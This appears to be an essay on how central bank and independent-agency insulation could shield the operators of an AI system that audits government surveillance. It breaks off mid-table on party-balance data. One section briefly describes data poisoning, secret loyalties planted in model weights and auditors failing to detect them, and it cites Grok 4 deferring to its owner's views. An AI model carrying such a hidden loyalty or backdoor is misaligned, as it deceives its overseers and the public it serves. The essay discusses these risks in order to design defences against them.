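# Central banks and independent agencies as models for insulating the operators of a protective AI system

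## What the operators of a protective AI do, and how public bodies are insulated

A protective AI system is built to guard people's rights or check that institutions follow their rules. It might look for discrimination in police stops, check whether a benefits office follows its own regulations, or audit an intelligence agency. Its operator body is the organisation that trains, updates, runs or can stop it. Its staff can change what the system does, so anyone who wants the system to overlook something has a reason to pressure the operator body.

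Democracies have dealt with a similar problem for more than a century by giving certain powers, such as setting interest rates or acting against unfair business practices, to public bodies that politicians do not direct from day to day. Insulation refers to the legal and practical arrangements that make it hard for outsiders to steer such a body's decisions. Its purpose is to prevent capture, which is control of the body by an interest it ought to serve impartially or restrain, such as a president, a ministry, a company or a whole industry.

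One reason to want a protective AI system comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could weaken people's control over their institutions. Police officers, soldiers and intelligence analysts can refuse an order, which restrains governments. AI could automate much of their work and so remove the people who might refuse. A system that checks the state's conduct could restore some of that restraint, but only if the state does not control the system.

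### An AI auditor for government surveillance

A protective AI could, for example, audit a government's use of its surveillance powers and publish the violations it finds. This example is invented, but people already carry out similar audits in the United States. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The collection also includes messages that Americans send to those foreigners, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search part of it for an American's name, email address or phone number, which officials call a US-person query. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but that surveillance may continue under existing court orders for up to a year from their issue.

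*Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, describes how the FBI's queries are audited. Each query leaves a record of the search term, the date, the analyst and their written justification. Each week, a team of seven FBI auditors reviews every query about a US person, and the Department of Justice separately reviews them all. The FBI counted 7,413 such queries in 2025, down from 57,094 in 2023. Of those it ran from April to November 2024, 98.5% complied with the rules. The FBI's auditors check only a sample of queries about foreigners. A government study in May 2025 found that the FBI lacked the resources to introduce near-real-time monitoring within a year.

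An AI auditor could fill those gaps. It would read each record as the analyst creates it, compare the justification with the case file and the legal standard, and publish the violations with secret details removed. *Data-driven Intelligence Oversight* (Vieth-Ditlmann, 2019) proposed parts of this idea: software that looks for suspicious patterns in database searches, a monitor for overdue deletions, and a tracker that follows each authorisation through to the use of the data. Some oversight bodies already used such tools in 2019.

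For a decade, human audits missed a type of query that FBI analysts were running. From 2014, analysts could narrow their search results with a "participants filter", which picked out the communications of one person in contact with a target. A Justice Department review raised the matter in August 2024, and in February 2025 the department decided that each use of the filter was a separate query. Until then, the software had required no justification or approval for using the filter and had kept no count. PCLOB staff judged the privacy risk probably minimal, since the filter nearly always returned a subset of what the first search had already found. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objects that nobody knows the true number of queries for 2024 or can take the reported rise in compliance at face value. Both may be right, since the harm may have been small even though the 98.5%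 compliance figure covers only the queries the software logged. An AI auditor relying on those logs would also have missed the filter searches.

### The operators' jobs

Running the AI auditor involves seven jobs, and a person who controls any one of them could bend the system without an open fight.

1. Somebody writes the specification, the written statement of how the system should behave. The filter episode shows how much can hang on one definition. If "query" means only the first search, later uses of the filter never count, and the auditor reports a clean record while working exactly as designed. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes that the public take part in drafting such documents, partly because full state control would concentrate too much authority in government hands. That worry is stronger than usual when the state is also the party under audit.

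2. Somebody chooses the training data. The auditor would learn from past queries that lawyers had marked as proper or improper. If the FBI's own lawyers do the marking, or somebody drops the hard cases, the model will probably reproduce their leniency. Deliberate tampering is harder to find. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that poisoned examples can bias a model while leaving no obvious trace in the finished system. They cite an experiment by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, in which 250 malicious documents sufficed to plant a hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

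3. Engineers train the model, which means setting its weights, the numbers that make it up. Someone with access at this stage could install what *A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls a secret loyalty: an intentional, undisclosed tendency to advance a particular actor's interests. The auditor might then pass every search that concerns the president's opponents. A tilt towards the owner can also arise by accident. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some political questions, which xAI called unintended.

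4. Somebody tests each update and approves it. An update that cuts false alarms may also let through the violations that someone wants hidden, and whoever picks the tests decides whether that comes to light. Outside testing helps less than one would hope. In an experiment by Lamerton and Roger (2026), which the same research agenda describes, auditors without access to the models' insides could not tell models with a narrow secret loyalty from ordinary ones, and questioning the models directly never worked. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that auditors examine the training data and training code too. Withholding approval is another way to bend the system. If the FBI changes its software and nobody approves a matching update, the auditor may go on checking records that no longer cover what analysts do.

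5. Somebody holds the weights. An agency with its own copy could try out draft justifications in private until it found wording that passes. It could also alter the copy and put it in place of the approved model, unless someone outside checks that the two match.

6. Somebody runs the computers, and so controls what goes in and what comes out. Logs can arrive late or incomplete; the Justice Department already depends on logs that the FBI sends it. Holding back the results takes no technical skill at all. The court that supervises the surveillance programme issued a classified opinion in March 2026, and two senior senators asked for its publication within 15 days. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported in late September that the legal deadline had passed almost two weeks earlier without a release. The privacy group EPIC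 has since sued for the opinion, which it describes as documenting "major compliance problems".

7. Somebody can stop the system. A shutdown is visible, but a pause for maintenance looks routine and can last for months. Someone needs this power all the same, because a faulty auditor could accuse innocent analysts or expose real secrets.

Several organisations could share this work. A company could train the model while a public board approves the updates and a ministry supplies the machines. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which concerns government agencies' own use of AI, warns that auditors inside an agency may lack independence or share the blind spots of the teams they review. It proposes adding oversight by Congress's audit office, the inspectors general and a central review office. That central office sits within the president's budget office, so it would do little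 to protect an auditor whose findings embarrass the president.

### Political pressure and industry pressure

Elected officials can dismiss the members of an operator body, threaten them, cut the budget, or wait for vacancies and appoint friends. In early 2025 President Trump removed two members of PCLOB, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. A federal judge ruled in May that the removals were unlawful, because an unlimited power to dismiss would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The federal appeals court in Washington suspended that order pending the appeal (D.C. Circuit, 2025). In November 2026 James (2026) was still urging the court to side with the board, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. PCLOB had published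 its surveillance report that April as a staff report. It had one sitting member, too few for the quorum it needs to act.

Companies cannot dismiss public officials, but they can influence them by offering well-paid jobs later, which gives officials a reason not to offend a future employer. Some agencies also depend on fees from the firms they supervise. Firms hold information that the agency lacks, and they lobby the lawmakers who set its powers. The AI auditor would face such pressure from the phone and internet companies that hand over data under the surveillance programme, and from whichever firm supplied the underlying model or the computers. The supplier would probably be harder to deal with, because its engineers may understand the system better than anyone at the operator body.

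These pressures need different defences, because a rule against dismissal over policy does not counter the influence of a job offer. That takes a rule such as a ban on later employment in the industry. The pressures can also combine, when a company persuades a politician to act for it. In *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, Branch (2026) notes that large technology companies and their executives have become more active in national politics, and argues that this makes the perceived independence of an AI regulator more important.

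### The Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Reserve is the central bank of the United States, and Congress has given it the goals of maximum employment and stable prices. The usual argument for keeping politicians away from interest rate decisions is that they gain from low rates before an election, while the resulting inflation tends to arrive later. The president nominates and the Senate confirms the seven governors who head the bank. Their 14-year terms are staggered, so a new president inherits most of the board. A president can remove a governor only "for cause", which Kohn (2026), a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, said in a lecture is generally taken to mean serious misconduct, not disagreement over policy. The bank controls its own budget, and Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, adds that its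 money comes from interest on government securities, not from Congress. Presidents of the regional Reserve Banks also take part in interest rate decisions. Regional boards choose them, subject to the governors' approval, so they don't owe their posts to politicians. By Kohn's account, the insulation covers monetary policy and emergency lending to banks, but not bank regulation, which is more inherently political.

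The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the older model for a regulator. Congress created it in 1914 to police competition, and later expanded its role to protect consumers from unfair and deceptive practices. Before 2025, five commissioners served staggered seven-year terms, no more than three could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. According to Branch, the commission had several members so that they would have to deliberate, a party limit to expose decisions to opposing views, and long terms so that commissioners could build expertise and pursue a policy past the next election. The FTC was always less insulated than the Federal Reserve, because Congress votes on its budget every year. The president also picks its chair, and courts can review its actions. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the protection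 against dismissal for commissioners like these, but kept it for the Federal Reserve.

Central banks and independent agencies have never been free of control, and on most accounts they should not be. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that delegating power to them works because the legislature or the electorate can monitor them, judge their performance and take the power back. Rost doubts that this would hold for an AI far more capable than its overseers. The argument still applies to the operators of a protective AI, because they are people. But a legislature that cannot tell whether someone has altered the model has already lost part of its ability to monitor them.

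### Independence in law and in practice

Independence in law is the protection a statute provides, such as length of term, grounds for dismissal and source of money. Independence in practice is how free the body is from outside steering, and the two can differ. Kohn recalls that Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon pressed Federal Reserve chairs hard, behind the scenes, for easier policy, without needing to rewrite the statute. Kohn thinks legal protection is insufficient without the norms that presidents appoint qualified people who will use their own judgement and that they do not treat disagreement as grounds for dismissal. Kohn says President Trump has in effect been challenging the second norm.

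Even an agency's legal insulation can be uncertain. In the PCLOB case, the appeals court is considering whether Congress restricted the president's power to remove members at all. Changes in practice may also be hard to see from outside. The FTC keeps much of its 1914 structure after the Supreme Court's ruling. Branch expects the agency's closer alignment with the White House to show up gradually in enforcement priorities and readings of the law, rather than in open declarations of loyalty.

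The gap could be even wider for an operator body. A statute might give its board long terms and its own funding, while the engineers who prepare the training data and train the model work for a contractor that depends on a ministry for most of its business. The ministry could then influence the model through the contractor, even though the board members are secure in their posts.

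## The mandate: who sets the goal, who pursues it and who can override

Secure posts and a protected budget shield people whatever goal they pursue, so lawmakers have to decide what an insulated body is for before they decide how to shield it. They do this in its mandate, which is the goal and powers the law gives it. Central bank mandates are the best-studied case, because economists worked out in the 1970s and 1980s why a government might want to give up a power it could keep.

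### Why a government would tie its own hands

Suppose a government promises low inflation, and workers and firms believe it when they agree wages for the coming year. The government can then gain by breaking its promise. If prices rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to what it produces, so firms hire more and output rises for a while. People learn to expect this and stop believing the promise. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A policymaker who makes the best choice at each moment can end up worse off than one who cannot depart from a plan. Robert Barro and David Gordon developed the idea into a theory of inflation in 1983.

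In a standard version of the model, the policymaker chooses inflation so as to make this loss as small as possible:

½[aπ² + (π − πᵉ − k)²]

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages. Output rises above its normal level by the difference between the two. The policymaker wants output to exceed normal by k and places weight a on keeping inflation low.

Wages are set before the policymaker chooses inflation, so the policymaker has to take πᵉ as given. The loss is smallest where its slope is zero, at aπ + (π − πᵉ − k) = 0, which gives π = (πᵉ + k)/(1 + a). With k = 2 and a = 1, the policymaker chooses 1% if people expect no inflation and 1.5% if they expect 1%. Expected and chosen inflation are equal only at 2%. In general, setting πᵉ equal to π gives π = k/a, which is called the inflation bias. With k = 2, it is 2% when a = 1 and 0.5% when a = 4. Because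 people expect this inflation, output stays at its normal level and the country gains nothing from it. With a = 1 the loss is 4, compared with 2 for a policymaker who could credibly promise zero inflation.

Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments delegate the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does, which amounts to raising a. The drawback is that this person does less to offset unexpected shocks. Suppose an oil shock cuts output by 2 points after people have agreed wages. The policymaker can reduce the loss by allowing extra inflation, and in the model offsets a share 1/(1 + a) of it, which is half when a = 1 and a fifth when a = 4. Rogoff concluded that the ideal central banker is stricter than the public, but not infinitely strict. With the numbers used here, a public with a = 1 does better under the a = 4 banker unless output shocks have a standard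 deviation above roughly 4.6 percentage points, which would be a very unstable economy.

In *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995), Carl Walsh looked for a way to avoid that drawback. His central banker shares the public's preferences but pays a fixed penalty for each point of inflation. A penalty of k per point adds k to the slope above and exactly cancels the temptation to inflate, without changing the banker's response to shocks.

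| Who decides | Usual inflation | Inflation after the shock | Output after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker with a = 1 | 2% | 3% | 1 point below normal |
| Stricter banker, a = 4 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.6 points below normal |
| Banker with a = 1 and Walsh's contract | 0% | 1% | 1 point below normal |

The contract looks best in theory, but somebody has to enforce it. Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that a government that wants a boom has no reason to collect the penalty, so the contract only moves the commitment problem from the bank to the government.

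The model also gives less support to independence as such than people often assume. An independent banker with a = 1 produces the same 2% inflation as a politician with a = 1. The economist John Cochrane makes this point in Chicago Booth's *Does the US Need an Independent Fed?*, and he sees little sign that presidents or senators pick central bankers who are much stricter than themselves. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, wrote in 1998 that he had never felt the temptation in the model and doubted that his colleagues had. If central bankers don't aim for output above normal, k is zero and the bias disappears. Independence would then be useful simply because it takes the decision away from people who do feel the temptation.

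A government that owes a lot can inflate the debt away, and lenders who expect this will charge higher interest. Cochrane thinks central bank independence has historically been more valuable as protection against this than against pre-election stimulus. But governments face similar temptations elsewhere, for example to tax factories heavily once investors have built them, and no country hands its tax policy to an independent agency. So a commitment problem alone can't justify insulation.

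### Choosing the goal and choosing the means

In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished goal independence, a central bank's freedom to choose what to aim for, from instrument independence, its freedom to choose how to reach an aim that others have set, for instance by raising or lowering interest rates. Most later writers use this distinction. Debelle and Fischer favoured giving central banks only instrument independence.

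New Zealand comes close to this. The finance minister issues a written remit, and a committee at the central bank sets interest rates to meet it. The New Zealand Government's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Replacement of Remit for Monetary Policy Committee)* (2021) added a statement that the government wanted more sustainable house prices, partly by discouraging investors from buying existing homes. At the time, the bank's legal objectives were stable prices and maximum sustainable employment. In December 2023, weeks after a change of government, the Parliament of New Zealand's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Economic Objective) Amendment Act 2023* (2023) removed the employment objective, leaving only price stability. Politicians changed the committee's goal publicly and did not have to pressure its members.

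The Federal Reserve has more say over its goals. Congress gave it two goals without putting a figure on either, and the Fed itself chose the 2% inflation target. In practice, goals and means can be hard to separate. For example, defining a "query" for the AI surveillance auditor looks like a technical choice about means, but it also settles part of the goal.

### Tucker's tests for legitimate insulation

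Showing that insulation would work is different from showing that a democracy should allow it. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, took up the second problem in *Unelected Power* (2018). Among the conditions Tucker sets for handing a power to an insulated body, four concern the goal itself:

- Lawmakers can state the goal, and outsiders can monitor whether the body is meeting it.
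- The public's preferences about the goal are reasonably settled. If voters still disagree about what they want, an election should decide it.
- Elected politicians have a commitment problem, so that they would predictably drift from a goal the public wants them to keep.
- The body will not have to make large choices about who gains and who loses, or about society's values.

In a later article for the Cato Institute, Tucker argues that the first condition matters because an official with a vague goal can call almost any decision a success, so the delegation commits nobody to anything. Tucker contrasts a numerical target for annual inflation, which gives outsiders something definite to check, with an instruction to maintain "price stability and full employment over the medium to long term", which does not. Tucker does not want a formula for interest rates as well, because economists don't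 know enough to write one and legislators could not explain it to voters, though they could explain why low inflation is good.

An agency's performance is hard to judge when its goals are vague or numerous. According to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, lawmakers widened its objectives between 1936 and 1964 to cover economic and social welfare, production, trade, employment and prices. A bank with that many objectives can nearly always point to one that is going well. A 1989 act made price stability the main objective. The Federal Trade Commission's task of stopping "unfair" practices has a similar weakness, since people disagree about what counts as unfair.

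The distribution test is harder to apply. Every change in interest rates helps either borrowers or savers, so a strict reading would rule out independent monetary policy. Tucker answers that lawmakers should decide any major distributive effects when they delegate the power, rather than leave them to officials' discretion.

Tucker also has to explain why officials would stick to a mandate once nobody can easily punish them, and the answer given is esteem. Officials who care more about their standing among peers and the public than about popularity or their next job will want to be seen to deliver what the legislature asked for. This requires a public that can tell whether they have delivered it and a profession that still honours those who do. The mechanism seems fairly fragile, and Tucker acknowledges that it only works in some societies.

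The article also makes an argument that does not depend on economic performance. Printing money can work as a tax because it reduces the value of people's savings. Parliaments fought for centuries to stop rulers from taxing without consent. A president who controlled the money supply could get around the need for consent, so Tucker concludes that the elected executive is the last body that should hold that power. This reasoning probably applies to a protective AI system more directly than the inflation model does, because the danger there is also that the government would control something meant to limit it. Whether an AI's specification could pass the four tests is a separate and harder question.

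### Overrides that ministers must use in the open

Some countries let elected ministers overrule an independent central bank as long as they do it publicly. Canada adopted this arrangement after its central bank governor, James Coyne, resigned in 1961 over a dispute with the government. The dispute began over his pension and spread to monetary policy, and the law at the time left it unclear who was responsible for interest rates. Coyne's successor, Louis Rasminsky, insisted that the government take ultimate responsibility and give its orders openly if it disagreed with the bank. Parliament later wrote this into law.

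Under the Government of Canada's *Bank of Canada Act* (1985), the finance minister and the governor must consult regularly. If they still disagree, the minister may, with the cabinet's approval, give the governor a specific written directive that applies for a stated period. The bank must obey it, and the government must publish it immediately and lay it before Parliament within 15 days, or soon after Parliament next sits. Canadian ministers appear never to have issued a directive. The Fraser Institute's *Ebb and Flow of Bank of Canada Independence* lists settling who is ultimately responsible among the changes that made an ambiguous and opaque relationship clearer.

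Australia's procedure has more steps. The Reserve Bank Act, as amended by the Parliament of Australia (2025), first requires the treasurer and the bank's board to try to agree. If they fail, the board gives the treasurer a written statement. The treasurer may then recommend a policy to the governor-general, who acts on ministers' advice and can impose it by order. The treasurer must tell the board that the government accepts responsibility for the policy. Within 15 sitting days, each house of Parliament receives the order, the government's explanation and the board's statement, so anyone can compare the two sides.

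An official review of the bank recommended abolishing this power. According to a committee of the Parliament of Australia, no government had ever used it, but the review thought its existence put the bank's independence at risk and noted that countries whose governments had intervened in monetary policy had ended up with higher inflation. In evidence cited in the Parliament's *Views on the bill*, the economist Steven Hamilton replied that an unused check can still matter in a national crisis. He pointed to the Depression of the 1930s, when the head of the Commonwealth Bank, then Australia's central bank, obstructed the treasurer's plans to spend more.

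The government agreed to keep the override power in exchange for the Greens' votes on its other reforms, according to AAP's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light*. The Greens had earlier wanted the government to use the power to force an interest rate cut, but it refused. The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* (2024) therefore left the power in place and replaced only the neighbouring rule on keeping the government informed.

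The fact that a government has never used its override is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. According to Desi Australia (2025), Australian governments sometimes considered using theirs, and each time one side backed off or the two compromised. If the board gives way when the treasurer hints at the override, Parliament receives no document about it. Daly, in *Central Bank Independence*, raises the possibility that where the law provides a formal way to direct a body, ministers may not lawfully direct it in any other way. If courts accepted that, an override clause would make informal pressure easier to challenge, though someone would still have to find out about it.

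New Zealand's override changes the bank's goal but leaves the interest rate decision with the committee. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Monetary Policy) Amendment Act 2018* allowed the governor-general, on the minister's advice, to order the bank to pursue different economic objectives for up to 12 months. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021* still lets such an order replace the usual objective. Governments there seem not to have used this power either. They have had little need to, since the minister writes the remit and a government with a majority can amend the statute.

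American law is much less clear about who can override the central bank. Skinner (2020), in *Executive Override of Central Banks*, compares the US Treasury's powers over the Federal Reserve with the British Treasury's over the Bank of England. Under a clause in the Federal Reserve's founding act, the Treasury secretary prevails where the two bodies' powers appear to conflict. Skinner concludes from the legislative history that Congress wrote the clause to protect the Treasury's role in bank supervision, and few scholars have paid attention to it since. A vague, neglected clause is probably the worst kind of override, because officials can't tell when it applies and no one is required to publish its use.

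### Duties to publish and testify

Legislators can judge whether an override is justified only if they know what the body has been doing. New Zealand's central bank must produce a statement of intent, a statement of the performance it expects, an annual report, and reports on the effects of its regulation. Australia's monetary policy board must keep the government informed of its policies. American law requires the chair of the Federal Reserve to testify before Congress twice a year, and the Fed publishes the minutes of each interest rate meeting three weeks later. In Britain, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister when inflation is more than one percentage point away from the 2% target. The British duty is easy to enforce because anyone can check the inflation figure to see whether a letter is due.

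In Tucker's account, officials answer to the legislature for how they have used their power, and legislators answer to voters for delegating it and for letting the arrangement continue. Neither form of accountability works if legislators don't understand what they delegated. Tucker therefore wants central bankers to speak in the public's language and explain any departure from their usual practice. They can delay some disclosures when early publication would do harm.

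A bad report may have no consequences for the officials responsible. *Reform the Federal Reserve's Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes* (Katz and Miran, 2024) complains that Federal Reserve officials may have to resign over improper personal trading but not over ruinous policy errors. Reporting duties also fail if the people who owe the report can ignore the deadline, as happened when the surveillance court's opinion was not released on time.

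### How narrow the remit has to be

A body can gradually come to fail Tucker's tests by taking on work that nobody would have insulated at the start. Cochrane thinks the Federal Reserve has done this. Its mandate sets two goals and implies "and nothing else", but since 2008 it has bought mortgage securities, which steers credit towards housing, and has rescued financial firms at the public's risk. In 2020 it created money to buy about $5 trillion of new government debt, then kept interest rates low for a year. Cochrane thinks the bank cooperated willingly and was not following political orders. If he is right, rules against dismissal would not have prevented this. He would instead give the bank a stronger anti-inflation mandate and fewer tools. Congress would have to declare any exception openly and take responsibility for it, much as the Australian treasurer must.

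Katz and Miran agree about the drift but favor different tools. They doubt that lawmakers can list in advance everything a central bank may need in a crisis, and think the broad public agreement on narrow mandates that Tucker hopes for is unlikely soon. They would let the president dismiss the bank's governors at will, and would balance this by having state governors choose the directors of the regional Reserve Banks and giving those banks more votes. They would also move bank regulation and emergency lending to separate units under presidential appointees.

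Bank supervision is where the dispute becomes most concrete. The Federal Reserve examines banks and can order them to change how they operate. Skinner, in *The Independence of Central Bank Supervision*, argues that this work differs from monetary policy in five ways:

- Supervisors coerce particular firms and people. They can fine a bank or bar a banker from the industry.
- Their goals, such as "safety and soundness", have no definition that would let Congress check their judgement.
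- Many of their standards come from informal international committees whose negotiations Congress cannot see.
- Supervision has followed each president's agenda, including deregulation under Trump and climate risk under Biden, whereas good monetary policy often means doing what is unpopular.
- One official, the vice chair for supervision, largely sets the agenda, while twelve people vote on interest rates.

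Skinner concludes that supervision is an executive power, that the president should be able to remove the officials who lead it, and that Congress should separate it from the rest of the board. In slides on the same subject, Skinner (2024) argues that the vice chair fits neither of the exceptions the Supreme Court had recognised to the president's removal power. But if supervisors already follow the president's agenda, their legal insulation does little harm to democratic control, and perhaps little good either.

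Bamzai and Nielson (2024) hold that Congress may make monetary policy independent of the president, but that the Federal Reserve's executive functions put that independence at constitutional risk. Kevin Warsh, a Federal Reserve governor from 2006 to 2011, has defended independence for monetary policy but questioned it for supervision. DeLong, in *Does the Federal Reserve Deserve Deference as a Bank Regulator?*, calls this distinction weird.

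Daniel Tarullo, who as a governor led the Federal Reserve's regulatory work after the financial crisis, thinks the split between regulation and monetary policy cannot work while the same people do both jobs. *Can the Federal Reserve Be Split in Two?* (Tarullo 2025) starts from a February 2025 executive order that put independent agencies' regulations under White House review but exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. A president enforces such an order by dismissing people who disobey it. If the law let a president dismiss a governor over regulation but not over interest rates, a president angry about interest rates could write a short letter citing the governor's "approach to financial regulation". To protect the governor, a court would have to investigate the president's real motive, which American courts are very reluctant to do. Investors might disregard the stated reason anyway,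 because the president would still have removed someone who votes on interest rates.

The work of monetary policy and bank supervision also overlaps. When the Federal Reserve lends to a bank that is short of cash, it creates money, which is monetary policy. Whether the bank qualifies depends on its financial health, which a supervisor judges. A writer for the law blog Notice & Comment raises the same difficulty in separating the two.

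Tarullo therefore wants protection for everything a governor does, and accepts that the only legal alternative may be to take regulation away from the Federal Reserve. That alternative is fairly close to Skinner's structural separation. They disagree about whether supervision deserves insulation, but Tarullo mainly argues against protecting one person's job for some duties and not others, and this argument is much weaker against giving those duties to different bodies. The central banks of Canada and Japan operate without regulatory powers, although they have to work closely with the regulators. Britain moved supervision out of the Bank of England in the late 1990s and moved it back in 2013, after the financial crisis had exposed poor coordination between the separate bodies.

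Tarullo's argument bears on which jobs an operator body's officials should hold. If the official who approves updates to an AI auditor also runs an ordinary government programme, a minister who dislikes the auditor's findings can dismiss that official over the programme and appoint a more accommodating replacement.

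## Boards and staggered fixed terms

A president or minister who cannot dismiss an official can still wait for the official's term to end and then appoint someone more agreeable. Lawmakers can lengthen the wait by replacing the single official with a board whose members' terms end on different dates. Staggered terms work only if members serve them out, but in the United States many members leave early, and since January 2025 President Trump has dismissed dozens more.

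### How long a takeover should take

Suppose a board has n seats and each term lasts T years. If the terms end at even intervals, a seat opens every T/n years. A new president who wants a majority of their own appointees has to fill ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 seats (the brackets mean rounding down), which takes about

(⌊n/2⌋ + 1) × T/n years.

The Federal Reserve Board has seven seats and 14-year terms, so a seat opens every two years and appointing a majority of four takes about eight years, as long as a president can normally serve. The FTC has five seats and seven-year terms, so a seat opens every 1.4 years and appointing a majority of three takes about 4.2 years, slightly longer than one presidential term.

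According to the Federal Reserve, one governor's term ends on 31 January of each even-numbered year. A president who takes office in January 2029 could therefore fill seats in 2030, 2032, 2034 and 2036, and would have appointed a majority of the board only in the last year of a second term. A one-term president would fill two seats.

The first members need terms of different lengths to start the rotation. When Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, it gave the first five commissioners terms of one, two, three, four and five years. Anyone who replaces a member who leaves early also has to serve only the rest of that member's term. If a Federal Reserve governor resigns six years into a 14-year term, the successor serves only the remaining eight, so the end dates stay two years apart. If every replacement started a new 14-year term, several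 resignations close together could bunch the end dates and let a later president fill several seats at once.

### Early departures shorten the delay

*Disappearing Commissioners* (Feinstein and Zaring, 2024) uses the service records of 684 former members of eleven American commissions. Federal Reserve governors served 6.6 years on average, less than half a full term. A board of n members who stay A years on average loses one about every A/n years, so A can replace T in the formula. The table makes this substitution for four boards, including the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which rules on complaints that employers or unions have broken labour law.

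| Board | Seats | Legal term | Years to a majority if members serve full terms | Average service | Years to a majority at average service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 7 | 14 years | 8.0 | 6.6 years | 3.8 |
| FTC | 5 | 7 years | 4.2 | 5.4 years | 3.3 |
| NLRB | 5 | 5 years | 3.0 | 4.5 years | 2.7 |
| SEC | 5 | 5 years | 3.0 | 4.1 years | 2.4 |

Early departures cut the Federal Reserve's delay by more than half, so a president can expect to appoint a majority of the board within a single term. The average length of service used for this estimate goes back to 1914, when governors had shorter terms, but excluding the earlier years makes little difference. *Federal Reserve Board* (Leubsdorf 2025) puts average service since 1936 at 6.9 years, which gives a delay of 3.9 years. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2015) found that one governor leaves in a typical year, twice the rate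 expected if all governors served full terms.

These figures are rough, because members choose when to leave. Devins and Lewis (2008) measured the delay directly in *Not-So-Independent Agencies*, using records from 1921 to 2005. After the White House changed parties, a new president needed 26 months on average to appoint a majority of a commission's members, which is shorter than any delay in the table. One likely reason is that some members leave when the president who appointed them does, though others stay longer. After a change of party, commissioners from the new president's party left about 11 months before their terms ended, compared with four and a half months for those from the other party.

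Feinstein and Zaring also found that ordinary commissioners (those who are not the chair) have been serving for less time, with the average falling from 6.0 years in the 1980s to 3.9 in the 2010s. Chairs' service did not shorten in the same way. An ordinary commissioner's starting year explains only about 2% of the variation in length of service, so the trend is little help in predicting how long any one person will stay, but its effect accumulates across a board's members.

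Feinstein and Zaring suspect that members leave because the job has become less rewarding. Starting in the 1950s, presidents and Congress gave chairs control over staff, budgets and what the board votes on. One chair of the Federal Communications Commission barred career staff from talking to the other commissioners without permission. The chair's power also weakens staggering, because at many commissions a new president can make a sitting member the chair at once, and so gain control of the agenda and the staff long before gaining a majority of votes. If the chair of an AI auditor's board hired the engineers and decided which updates came to a vote, the other members' long terms would provide little protection.

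Feinstein and Zaring would give ordinary commissioners more say over the agenda and hold back part of their pay until they have served for a long time. By contrast, Katz and Miran conclude that very long terms make Federal Reserve governors more political, because nearly all governors resign early and can time their departure so that a president they like picks the successor. They propose eight-year terms that start at Senate confirmation, combined with dismissal at will. They say a new president would probably replace all seven governors early on, so their plan largely gives up on staggering.

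### Renewable and single terms

The leaders of the EU countries appoint the six members of the European Central Bank's executive board to nonrenewable eight-year terms. Replacing a majority takes about 5.3 years. The staggering matters less than it would in Washington, because no single politician makes the appointments and the six members share interest rate decisions with the governors of the national central banks.

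The ban on reappointment removes an official's incentive to please whoever could grant a second term. Without the ban, that incentive grows as the first term runs out. Even if nobody makes a threat, a commissioner with a year left can see that investigating the president's allies would probably end the chance of staying on. A fixed term is meant to stop a president from punishing officials for their decisions, but a president who can reappoint them can still lawfully punish them by refusing to.

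A Federal Reserve governor who has served a full 14-year term cannot have another, but someone who fills the rest of a departed governor's term can then receive a full one. Jerome Powell joined the board this way in 2012, and President Obama reappointed him two years later. The chair, who has more influence than anyone else on the board, serves renewable four-year terms. Leubsdorf finds that chairs have typically served eight years, or two full terms, so reappointment has been a real prospect for most of them.

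A Federal Reserve governor who loses the position of chair can stay on the board. Kevin Warsh replaced Powell as chair in May 2026, but Brookings' *Who has to leave the Federal Reserve next* notes that Powell's term as a governor runs until January 2028. A chair who is willing to stay on as an ordinary governor has less to fear from the president, and staying denies the president a vacancy to fill.

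Single terms also have drawbacks. The body loses experienced people on a fixed schedule, and elected politicians lose a peaceful way to replace someone who has done the job badly. The official will also need another job afterwards, and so may be tempted to please a future employer instead of the government.

### Party-balance rules

More than half of the American government's multimember agencies allow no more than a bare majority of members, such as three out of five, to belong to the same party. Sceptics have long suspected that presidents get around such rules by choosing people from the other party who secretly agree with them. A 1976 report for a Senate committee complained that presidents of both parties had avoided "bona fide, honest-to-God" members of the other side.

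Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance With Bite*, tested this with campaign donations. They used a database that scores donors from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative) based on the candidates they give to. They found scores for 578 of the 722 people presidents appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014, then compared each president's same-party appointees with those from the other party.

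| President | Gap between the two groups' average scores |
|---|---|
| Carter | 0.80 |
| Reagan | 0.80 |
| George H. W. Bush | 1.01 |
| Clinton | 1.62 |
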